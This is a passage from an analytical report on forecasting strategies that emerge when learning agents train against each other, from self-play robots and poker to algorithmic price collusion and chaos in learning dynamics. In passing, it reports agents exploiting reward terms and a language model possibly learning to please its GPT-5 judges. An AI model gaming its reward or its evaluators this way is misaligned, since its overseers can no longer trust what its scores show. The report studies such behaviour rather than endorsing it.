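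In a contest where one humanoid had to get past another, the blocker learned to raise its hand and the runner eventually learned to duck. In one sumo run, an agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Both responses are much less useful against an opponent that stands still. Bansal and colleagues report that different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run) often led to somewhat different behaviours. They also report that after very long training, agents became good against their own opponents but did not cope well with opponents from a run with another seed. A forecast that sumo wrestlers will learn to sidestep could therefore be right about one run and wrong about another, even with the same rules and reward.

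They also tried leaving the starter reward on throughout training. The kicker then carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, and a defender from the normal training easily stopped the kicker. The kicker probably learned to do this both because the reward subtracted its distance from the ball at every step and because the defender it trained with had learned to stand up but not to defend. A designer could have noticed the distance term in the reward formula.

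The oldest and most elaborate of these cases is Tierra, which Tom Ray built in 1990. In Tierra, self-copying programs share a computer's memory and compete for processor time, and no score is used to select them. According to Lehman and colleagues, parasites evolved that had no copying code of their own and ran their neighbours' code instead. They were shorter, so they took less processor time to copy. Hosts evolved immunity, parasites evolved ways around it, and "hyper-parasites" evolved that took processor time from parasites. Ray had hoped for an interesting tree of life, which is roughly what he got, but he expected to tinker for perhaps years before he saw one. It appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

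A strategy can depend on its opponents even if they are not learning. At a student tournament in 1997, programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board, and an evolved player won many games by placing its first mark extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their boards to include the mark, ran out of memory and crashed. Most of them used conventional search and did not adapt to their opponents. Lehman and colleagues class this as a software bug, but the bug was in the opponents, not the game.

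That case helps show what an autocurriculum adds. A designer can probe fixed opponents for weaknesses before training starts, but if the opponents are learning, some of their weaknesses don't exist yet. The designer can still make conditional forecasts, such as "if robots learn to follow blue, others will shine blue at the poison". Biologists know of similar deception among animals, so someone could well have made this forecast in advance, but it is hard to estimate how likely the robots are to learn to follow blue in the first place.

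To test whether a strategy belongs in this category, one can change the opponent and see whether the strategy still wins. Tesauro warned in 1995 that self-play without dice might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy" that works only against itself. He noted that researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go. Later defeats of superhuman Go programs suggest that greater playing strength does not remove the problem.

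### Language models that play against themselves

Recent work applies self-play to language models. *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, describes a single model that plays both sides of two-player zero-sum games in language. The aim is to improve the model's general reasoning, and the strategies it finds in the games are only a means to that.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of the word game Taboo. An attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender wins by working out the word before saying it. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1. The models first imitated conversations that other language models had produced, then played each other and learned from records of those games. Because an opponent in a record cannot respond to what the model has since learned, this self-play creates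 little or no autocurriculum unless researchers keep recording new games. Both the imitation and the fixed records make strange new strategies less likely.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, come closer to reporting a surprise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small model, to play both people in social situations with conflicting goals, such as a buyer and a seller who want different prices. Training used about 3,200 situations, with up to five turns for each person. In 100 conversations with the original model, the trained model showed more empathy, more persuasion and, above all, more willingness to compromise. Jiang and colleagues call it an interesting phenomenon that competing goals led to collaboration.

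The compromise is less puzzling given how the reward worked. The paper describes one participant's gain as necessarily the other's loss, but the reward added up seven scores that GPT-5 gave each participant, which covered the relationship between the two people and respect for social rules as well as reaching one's goal. A buyer and seller who part on good terms can both score well. A designer who read the list of criteria could reasonably have predicted compromise, so the behaviour does not clearly fit any of the three sources. A model from the same GPT-5 family also judged the final conversations, so training may partly have taught the trained model what such judges like.

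### What a collection of cases cannot show

A case report can establish that something happened. The parasites in Tierra, for example, show that the designer of a simulated world does not always know what will evolve in it. But no number of such cases can show how often designers fail to anticipate a strategy.

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They did not ask for experiments that had gone as planned. Only three of the stories clearly depend on competition between agents: the blue lights, the parasites and the five-in-a-row player. This count doesn't show that competition rarely causes surprises, because most people in that field evolve solutions to a fixed problem, and the collection doesn't record how many experiments of each type they ran.

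Invented numbers show how large the distortion could be. Suppose that competing agents across many projects develop 1,000 strategies, of which designers foresaw 950. If researchers write up half of the surprises but only 1% of the strategies they expected, readers will see 25 surprises and nine or ten fulfilled expectations. About 72% of the published strategies will be surprises, against a true share of 5%. In general, if p is the true share of surprises, and researchers report a surprise with probability s and an expected strategy with probability e, the published share is

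ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

The same 72% could arise if half of all strategies were surprises and researchers were only about 2.6 times as likely to report them as the others. We cannot tell from the published share which is the case without an independent estimate of s and e.

Even the direction of the bias is uncertain in ordinary research papers. Lehman and colleagues say that most surprises in their field were never published. Researchers fixed the bug, reran the experiment and reported the final version as though it were the only one, partly because reviewers expect this. Research papers therefore probably leave out many surprises, whereas collections of anecdotes consist almost entirely of them.

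Written forecasts would help, but few teams seem to make them. Sims's precaution against falling reflects the only expectation in these cases that clearly existed before the relevant runs. The others, including Ray's guess about years of tinkering, were reported along with the outcome. Large projects may also lack written forecasts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits people by name for building OpenAI Five, running its matches against humans and doing the follow-up experiments, but credits nobody with forecasting its strategies. This is weak evidence, since a list of major contributions might well omit a forecast.

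Calling a result "surprising" does not replace such records. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own experience. That seems fair, but their surprise is still poor evidence of what was foreseeable. Authors also use the word differently. Jaderberg and colleagues apply it to a game in which the agents adopted familiar human tactics. Bansal and colleagues call the ducking and sidestepping "interesting" and use "surprisingly" only for a result about which past opponents are best to train against.

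A fair denominator would require a list of training runs fixed before the results are known, including uneventful runs and repeats with other seeds. Before each run, the designers would write down the strategies they expected, with a probability and a rough time of appearance for each. Afterwards, people who had not seen the forecasts would catalogue the strategies in every run with equal care. They would need a rule for what counts as one strategy, since one agent raising a hand and its opponent ducking in response could count as one or two. Jaderberg and colleagues automatically sorted their agents' play into 32 clusters of behaviour, which might be a starting point, although a cluster of similar movements is not necessarily a strategy.

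With such records, researchers could calculate what share of the strategies that appeared had been on the designers' lists, and what share of the listed strategies appeared. Both figures are needed, because a designer who lists every imaginable strategy will rarely miss one, but most of the strategies on the list will not appear.

Lehman and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. This would be cheap and worth doing, but it would rely on memory, which hindsight can distort. They also believe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, though even these researchers still get comical results from new simulations. They give no figures to support this. Comparing dated forecasts by new and experienced researchers about the same runs would show whether they are right, and how much of the skill carries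 over to an environment new to both groups.

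## Strategies predicted before learning agents showed them

Some strategies were predicted in print before learning agents showed them, so hindsight cannot have altered the forecasts. Most of the people who made these predictions were not building learning agents. By 1950, decades before programs taught themselves poker, game theorists had worked out that a good player must bluff, and how often. From about 2015, lawyers and economists warned that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, and simple algorithms later did so in simulations. The pricing forecast was vaguer than the poker one, and researchers still disagree about which version of it came true.

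### Bluffing in a three-card game

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) reduced poker to a game small enough to solve completely. Two players each put one unit into the pot (the ante) and draw one card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player passes or bets one more unit. If the first player passes, the second has the same choice. Whenever one player bets, the other must match the bet or fold and lose the ante. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

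Bluffing here means betting with the 1, which loses every comparison. Suppose the first player holds the 2, has passed and now faces a bet. The second player always bets with the 3. Let x be the probability that he also bets with the 1. Folding costs the first player 1. Matching wins 2 against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, for an average of

(2x − 2) / (1 + x)

This equals −1, the same as folding, when x = 1/3. If he bluffs less often, she should always fold her 2, and then he gains by bluffing more. If he bluffs more often, she should always match, and his bluffs lose money. By similar reasoning, he should match a bet one time in three when he holds the 2.

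Kuhn proved that the second player has no other optimal strategy. The first player has a range of them. She can bet her 3 as often as she likes in the first round, as long as she bluffs with the 1 a third as often and adjusts how often she matches a bet with the 2. When both play this way, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The first player then loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand.

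Kuhn's solution implied that a player with no psychology should bluff, even against an opponent who cannot be intimidated, at a rate determined by the payoffs. Poker players already knew about bluffing, but Kuhn noted that people generally considered it a psychological matter that mathematics could not explain. His solution also implied that the first player might sometimes pass with the 3, the best card, a play he called underbidding.

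The forecast is sensitive to those payoffs. For an ante a and a bet b smaller than 2a, the second player should bluff with probability b / (2a + b). The first player should bluff with the 1 about 31% of the time if the bet is 0.9 times the ante, but never if it is 1.1 times the ante. Neither player should bluff once the bet reaches twice the ante. A forecaster who had the bet slightly wrong could therefore predict bluffing from a player who should never bluff.

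Kuhn thought that only the amount of computation required kept real poker from being solved. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program that had learned two-player limit Texas hold'em by playing against itself. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game from it. Cepheus bluffs, and it could not have come so close to being unbeatable without bluffing. Bluffing and the reason for it carry over from Kuhn's game to Texas hold'em, though the figure of one third does not.

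Poker programs have still surprised professionals. Pluribus, a 2019 program that learned six-player no-limit hold'em through self-play, often opened a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous round. Professionals call this a donk bet and had generally considered it a mistake. Nobody could have found it by studying Kuhn's game, which deals no further cards after the first bet. The rules of hold'em determine whether the bet is good, but working that out takes about as much computation as the training run. The donk bet, unlike bluffing, was therefore probably not foreseeable in the sense used here.

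### The theory of collusion, and the warnings

Economists had a theory of how sellers can keep prices high without communicating. Each could earn more today by undercutting the other, so high prices last only if a seller who undercuts later loses more than it gained. In the simplest version, called the grim trigger, both charge the high price until one undercuts, and then both charge the competitive price forever.

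Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, later simulated a market that shows when this works. From their demand formula, each of two sellers earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price, the one that maximises their joint profit. A seller who undercuts the monopoly price in the best possible way earns 0.412 for one period. With a discount factor δ, colluding is worth 0.337 / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth 0.412 + 0.223δ / (1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good when

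δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4

Patient sellers can therefore sustain the monopoly price. But charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. The theory shows that collusion is possible and can be profitable, but not that a given learner will find it.

Several authors applied this theory to software before the 2020 experiment. Calvano and colleagues cite Bruno Salcedo, who argued in 2015 that optimised pricing algorithms would inevitably collude, though his argument assumes that each algorithm can periodically decode the others while they stay unchanged. They also cite work by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke in 2016 and 2017 and by Joseph Harrington in 2018. The US Federal Trade Commission discussed the possibility of algorithmic collusion at a hearing in November 2018, and the Canadian and British competition authorities published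 papers on it that year. Denicolò, Calzolari and colleagues say in *Algorithmic Pricing* (2019) that the concern is that algorithms could sustain collusion more effectively than people can.

The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019) reports that sceptics disagreed. They thought collusion without communication would be very difficult even for the smartest programs, and suspected that high prices in simulations only showed that the programs had failed to learn to compete. This disagreement made the forecast risky, and therefore more informative than a warning that no informed person disputed.

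The 2015 prediction had one partial precedent. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak trained simulated sellers that held back output and so raised prices. Anyone who predicted only high prices in 2015 could have relied on that result. But according to Calvano and colleagues, earlier work had looked at outcomes, not strategies, so the prediction that algorithms would learn to punish undercutting was still untested.

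### What the simulated sellers did

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action. Each entry estimates the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. Two sellers chose simultaneously from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous period. This gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After a seller charges price a in situation s, earns π and arrives in situation s′, it updates one entry:

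Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next prices a′, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old. At first the sellers explored by picking prices at random, and they did this less often as the run went on.

The profit gain measures how far the sellers got from competition towards monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

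The sellers captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring over competition, across a grid of 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings. In the main experiment, with δ = 0.95 and 1,000 sessions, they captured about 85%. Given the profits above, each seller earned roughly 0.32 per period, or 44% more than under competition.

The theory also correctly predicted several comparisons. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish anyone, priced almost competitively. Impatient sellers colluded less, with a gain of 16% at δ = 0.35. Below that value the gain rose slightly again, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that δ also changes how fast the algorithm learns.

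To see why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers froze the learned strategies and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 to 4%.

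The grim trigger, a strategy common in theoretical analyses, never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that random exploration would eventually set it off and trap both sellers in a price war. The sellers' behaviour looked more like the "stick-and-carrot" strategies that Dilip Abreu described in 1986, in which prices return to a high level after a short, harsh punishment, but the learned version was milder and more gradual. A forecaster who predicted the grim trigger would have correctly expected the sellers to use punishment, but not the form it took.

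Timing was the weakest part of the forecast. Learning took hundreds of thousands of periods, and Calvano and colleagues leave the time scale as an open issue. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw "no immediate reason for alarm" in 2022. The journal version concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on time scales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

Evidence from real markets supports the broad warning. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites work by Stephanie Assad and others that found evidence of collusion at German petrol stations after pricing algorithms became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) add a study of sellers on Amazon, but caution that such analyses typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices.

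### Did the sellers learn to punish?

Calvano and colleagues distinguish genuine collusion, in which sellers keep prices high because they have learned that undercutting brings retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which they have merely failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Customers pay too much in both cases, but only genuine collusion confirms the prediction that learning algorithms would discover the strategies in the economists' theory.

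The case for spurious collusion began when John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices even among sellers that could not have been punishing each other, because they had no memory or cared only about current profit. The 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues, partly a reply, traces this result to optimistic initialisation, in which every estimate in a seller's table starts far too high. A seller tries a price, earns less than it estimated, lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. It stops exploring once its estimates match its profits, so it can abandon a low price early and never discover that it would be profitable later. Calvano and colleagues also tested sellers without memory that explored at random instead, in a market where the product cost 1 to make and buyers would pay up to 2. Prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

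This is a good reply about sellers without memory, but it leaves open whether sellers with memory learn to punish. The 2023 paper acknowledges a puzzling finding by Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin that the original agents responded with a price war when a rival raised its price, as well as when it cut its price. A grim trigger strategy can also punish price rises, so the finding is compatible with genuine collusion. Still, it is odd for agents that learn by trial and error to punish a rival for making them better off.

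In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and examined the frozen strategies. They reproduced the original pattern, including the finding that a one-period price cut usually does not pay. In 960 of the pairs, they also reproduced the odd finding that the rival's price falls after a forced price rise.

Their explanation starts from the small number of possible price pairs. Two fixed strategies turn each pair into a definite next pair, so play must eventually repeat. For 914 pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle of prices, so those sellers would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance. The original authors had reported much the same in 2020, for 92% of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the sellers could restart cooperation.

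Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both sellers cut further before prices recovered, which would be strange if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level. This is some evidence of punishment, but perhaps not much, because a table of 225 separate entries need not produce a smooth return, particularly if training rarely visited those entries.

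Two further tests seem more telling. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained sellers with a scripted opponent that started at the high price and would punish any undercutting forever. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77% undercut it within four periods, although they could have kept the high price by not doing so. The researchers also calculated the best possible plan against each seller's actual partner, which earned 17.5% more on average than the learned strategy. So although the partner's reactions deterred a single price cut, they did not deter a well-planned series of moves.

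This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that both sellers were playing best responses in about half the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 2020 check as covering only single-step improvements. Their own main runs used a fixed training length instead of waiting for behaviour to settle. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, which is still substantial.

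What the sellers learned worked largely with the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues had found that the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% after a similar swap, then recovered as the sellers kept learning. The simulated wrestlers of Bansal and colleagues also did worse against opponents from other runs.

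Other recent evidence is mixed. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners lock in high prices and classifies this outcome as spurious. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a pricing algorithm trained through self-play that follows a win-stay lose-shift rule, repeating an action that worked and changing one that did not. This rule punishes deviations, and people in similar experiments rarely use it. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the strategies of colluding Q-learners as a punishment code, but relies on the 2020 results that the audit reinterprets.

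The broad forecast, that learning algorithms can raise prices without communicating, has held up on either reading. The narrower forecast, that they would learn threats strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable, looks doubtful for these agents, since a partner's reactions rarely deter an agent that undercuts competently. The broad forecast would have told a regulator to watch for the right outcome, but a regulator who searched the code for a threat might have found only a table trained on a narrow set of situations.

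### How many autocurricula are like this?

In both poker and pricing, the players choose among a few actions, the analyst knows what every combination of actions pays, and a theory of the game already exists. These features help explain these successes. Kuhn could list all thirty plays of his game, and Calvano and colleagues could compute the competitive and monopoly prices before they trained anything.

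Relaxing even one condition weakens the forecast. Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) finds that sellers who take turns setting prices can learn collusive equilibria when few prices are available. With more prices, they increasingly end up in price cycles that stay above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training length fixed and raised the number of available prices from 15 to 200, and prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, though they measured profits rather than prices and trained until behaviour settled. Prices stayed above the competitive level in all three studies, but their height and pattern depended on how many prices were available.

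A more serious limitation is that game theory can only evaluate strategies that someone has already listed. In the courier game from the start of the report, if the courier and the guard can only choose a doorway, theory shows that each should pick at random with equal probability and will win half the time. But the guard can also wedge the crate in one doorway and win every time. An analyst who left out the crate would solve the simpler game correctly but miss the guard's winning strategy.

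Most of the autocurricula described so far fail at least one condition. In hide-and-seek, sumo wrestling and Sims's contest over the cube, the reward is simple, but the effect of an action depends on the physics engine. Backgammon has exact rules and known payoffs, but no theory could evaluate its openings. The conditions hold best in small card games, simple auctions and markets with a few sellers. Researchers often choose such games because they can solve them, so the successes are a poor guide to how well theory would do in an environment built for another purpose.

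Language models add another difficulty. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three models released in 2024 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same basic conflict as pricing. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. The models knew the rules and the number of rounds, so standard theory predicts that they would defect in every round. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

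The models did move towards defection near the end, but they also cooperated. Their level of cooperation changed when the experimenters multiplied all the payoffs by the same number or gave the rules in Vietnamese instead of English, though in theory neither change should matter. These models were not learning from one another, so the result is little evidence of where an autocurriculum would take them. It does show that an analyst can know every payoff in a small, thoroughly studied game and still predict a player's behaviour badly, because the player brings habits from its earlier training.

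Designers can still apply game theory to part of a larger environment. For hide-and-seek, a designer could have written a small game in which hiders either lock the ramps or leave them free, and seekers fetch a ramp, search on foot or ride a box. Solving this game would have shown when each choice is worth making, but only someone who already knew that the simulator allows box riding would have included that option.

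## What mathematics says about predicting agents that learn from each other

If a designer knows every possible strategy and the payoff of every combination, she can use game theory to work out which strategies are worth playing, but it is much less useful for predicting what two learning agents will be doing at a given time. Researchers have shown that learning can cycle forever in very small games, that it can be chaotic, and that in some games no algorithm can determine whether play will ever reach a given state. These theorems rule out some forecasts, mostly about timing, but they don't show that emergent strategies are impossible to anticipate.

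### What the payoffs alone reveal

One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma described above, defecting dominates cooperating, so an analyst can rule out cooperation. She can also rule out any strategy that is not a best response to anything the opponents might do. Each removal may mean that other strategies are no longer best responses to anything the opponents might still do, so she repeats the process until she can remove no more. Game theorists call the remaining strategies rationalizable. She can then look for Nash equilibria among them.

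Finding a game's equilibria can be very informative. If the analyst of the courier game lists the crate trick, she finds that the guard wedges the crate in every equilibrium. But the path of learning depends on how hard the trick is to find by chance from a given starting position, how fast the agents adjust, and how much they remember, and her payoff table includes none of these.

In other games the analysis rules out very little. In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy is dominated, so all three are rationalizable, and the only equilibrium is to play each a third of the time.

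Viossat (2009) showed in *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* that in some games, evolution can remove every strategy used in any correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium lets players coordinate through a shared signal, and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In such a game, a designer who forecast only equilibrium strategies could miss every strategy that survives.

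Knowing that agents learn well isn't enough to predict their strategies. A learner has no regret if, in the long run, it does on average at least as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. When all players learn this way, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one action. However, *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a proof by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. An analyst therefore also needs to know which learning rule the agents use.

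### A cycle that never settles but is easy to predict

The replicator dynamic is one of the most thoroughly studied rules. Biologists use it to model competing species, and it also describes a simple kind of learning. Let xᵢ be the share of play that goes to action i, and let uᵢ be that action's average payoff against the opponent's current mix. If ū is the average payoff over all actions, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

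An action's share grows when the action does better than average, and it grows faster the more common the action already is. The ratio between two actions' shares changes at a rate set by the difference in their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always at least 2 points better than cooperating, so the ratio of cooperation to defection falls by a factor of at least e² ≈ 7.4 per unit of time, and the analyst was right to rule out cooperation for this learner.

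In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Two players who start with the same mix of moves follow the same path, so one set of shares describes both. Suppose they start at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Action | Share | Payoff against the mix | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | +0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

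The average payoff is zero, so each rate is the share times the payoff. Paper is growing because rock is common. Once paper is common, scissors will grow, and then rock again.

This never ends, because the product of the three shares stays constant. The product's proportional rate of change is the sum of the three payoffs, −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. The sum is zero at every other mix too, because each action beats one action and loses to another. The product therefore stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Play can't reach the equilibrium, where the product would be 1/27, or about 0.037, and no action can die out, because the product would then be zero. Play follows a closed curve, and each share swings between about 0.18 and 0.52.

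A forecaster can describe this rock-paper-scissors game completely, including its long-run averages, even though play never settles at its equilibrium. The logarithm of rock's share grows at a rate equal to scissors' share minus paper's. Over a full cycle, rock's share returns to its starting value, so scissors and paper must have had equal shares on average. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so each action's average share is one third, as in the equilibrium.

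Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved a similar result for a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". A player using such a rule adds up what each action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, with a penalty that usually keeps it from putting all its probability on one action. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which the players use every action, their strategies repeatedly return arbitrarily close to where they started, from almost every starting point.

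The proof tracks a set of starting points through the space of payoff totals. The set may change shape, but its volume stays the same. A conserved quantity, which in rock-paper-scissors amounts to the product of the shares, keeps the paths within a bounded region. A set that keeps its volume inside a bounded region must eventually overlap places it has already been.

These learners eventually stop using any actions that appear in no equilibrium, and keep shifting among the rest. Equilibrium analysis of a zero-sum game therefore predicts which of the listed actions they will keep using. For example, it correctly predicts that a guard who learns this way will end up using the crate trick if that trick is among its actions.

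### Learning in steps, and chaos

The replicator dynamic changes play continuously, but computers learn in steps, usually modelled by multiplicative weights. After each round, this method multiplies each action's share by exp(εuᵢ), where ε is the step size, and rescales the shares to sum to 1. With ε = 1, the mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes about (0.443, 0.397, 0.160), and the product of the shares falls from 0.030 to 0.028. It falls with every further step, so play spirals outwards instead of following a closed curve.

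In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved that multiplicative weights with small steps is chaotic in two-player zero-sum games, except trivial ones in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. Chaotic here means that nearly identical starting points move apart exponentially fast.

They too follow a cloud of starting points through the space of payoff totals, but in discrete steps the cloud grows. Each round multiplies its volume by about 1 + Cε², where ε is the step size and C is the variance of a certain combination of payoffs. C therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only in the trivial games. In matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match, C equals 1 at the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, a cloud near the equilibrium grows by 1% a round,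 and at that rate it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 rounds. A cloud that keeps growing cannot stay narrow in every direction, so points that began close together must end up far apart.

With step size ε, a small difference doubles within at most on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Smaller steps therefore allow longer forecasts, but measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten doubling times. The result also holds when players use different step sizes, reduce them slowly, or mix several rules from the same family.

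However, the chaos is in the payoff totals, which can differ widely while the behaviour hardly differs. If one of two actions is ahead by 20 points on the scale that sets the probabilities, the other has a probability of about two in a billion. If it is ahead by 40, that probability is smaller still, but an observer would not notice the difference. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, acknowledge that growing volume need not mean unstable play when the players are already close to using a single action.

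The same paper also shows that in rock-paper-scissors, there are starting points arbitrarily close to the even mix from which both players eventually use one action almost exclusively for a long time. They leave that state and return to a similar one infinitely often. This is a fairly specific prediction about a chaotic system, though it doesn't give the timing of these periods.

A small change to the algorithm can reverse this result. "Optimistic" multiplicative weights counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before, to guess the next one. In zero-sum games this makes the cloud shrink, which fits earlier proofs that play converges. But in coordination games, where the players' payoffs are identical, the optimistic version is chaotic and the ordinary version makes the cloud shrink. A designer therefore needs to know both the game and the algorithm to tell whether learning will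 be chaotic.

### Which games settle, and which do not

To see how common such behaviour is, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with 50 moves for each player. Their learners keep a score for every move. Each round, every score shrinks by a fraction α, then increases by the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves. The probability of choosing a move is proportional to exp(β × score), so a larger β means a stronger preference for moves that have worked. The correlation between the two players' payoffs, Γ, is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 if the payoffs are unrelated.

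Learning tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. With unrelated payoffs and long memories, it usually cycled or became chaotic. The most complex behaviour appeared when the correlation between the players' payoffs, Γ, was about −0.6 and they forgot almost nothing. Galla and Farmer write that they do not understand why. In the most complex case they show, a move that seemed abandoned, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², could later become common again.

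Galla and Farmer also estimated the boundary between learning that settles and learning that doesn't, using a method from the physics of disordered materials. They averaged over all the payoff tables they could have drawn, rather than following one. As the number of moves grows without limit, the average depends on a few summary quantities, which let them calculate when a small disturbance to a resting point dies away. For learners that adjust slowly, this depends only on Γ and the ratio α/β.

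They conclude that an analyst can predict the qualitative type of learning in advance by locating a game and its learners on this map. This is a class prediction in the sense used earlier, and it takes little computation. It is less reliable near the boundary, where the outcome varies from one payoff table to the next, and some runs followed a complicated path for a long time before suddenly settling. It also assumes that the game is a typical random draw. That is doubtful for a designed environment, where payoffs follow from physics or rules and nearby actions tend to have similar effects.

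Zero-sum games seem the easiest to predict in this study, yet Cheung and Piliouras proved that they are chaotic. The difference is memory. Multiplicative weights corresponds to α = 0, so it never forgets. Near the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

√((1 − α)² + β²/3)

With β = 0.1, play spirals outwards if α is zero but inwards if α is above roughly 0.0017. Losing 0.2% of the old scores per round is therefore enough to reverse the spiral, at least close to the equilibrium. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) likewise reports that memory loss can prevent chaos in games where drivers choose between routes.

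Other remedies have failed in games of that kind. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, studied a large population with two routes, each of which becomes slower as more people take it. Let x be the share on the first route, b its equilibrium share, and a the step size multiplied by the amount of traffic and adjusted for the costs. Multiplicative weights then gives

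x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)))

Each round multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium b by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the equilibrium stops attracting play once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). If b is 0.6, the threshold is about 8.3. Suppose a is 5 with 1,000 drivers. Play that starts near the equilibrium will settle there. With 2,000 drivers on the same roads, a is 10 and play will not settle. With still more traffic, play typically becomes chaotic. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that chaos persists in large populations even if drivers take bigger steps when the routes look equally good and smaller steps when one is clearly better.

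Even here, the long-run average of x is still b. With a fixed step size, each round adds a(b − x) to the logarithm of x/(1 − x). Play eventually stays within a range that excludes 0 and 1, so this logarithm stays bounded, and the deviations of x above and below b must cancel in the long run. A road planner could therefore forecast the average traffic on each route very accurately and still be unable to forecast the traffic on a particular day.

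### Games that can imitate other systems

Replicator learning can produce many kinds of behaviour besides chaos. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, with suitably chosen payoffs, it can approximate essentially any smooth system, such as a model of the weather or of a chemical reaction, to any accuracy and for any finite time.

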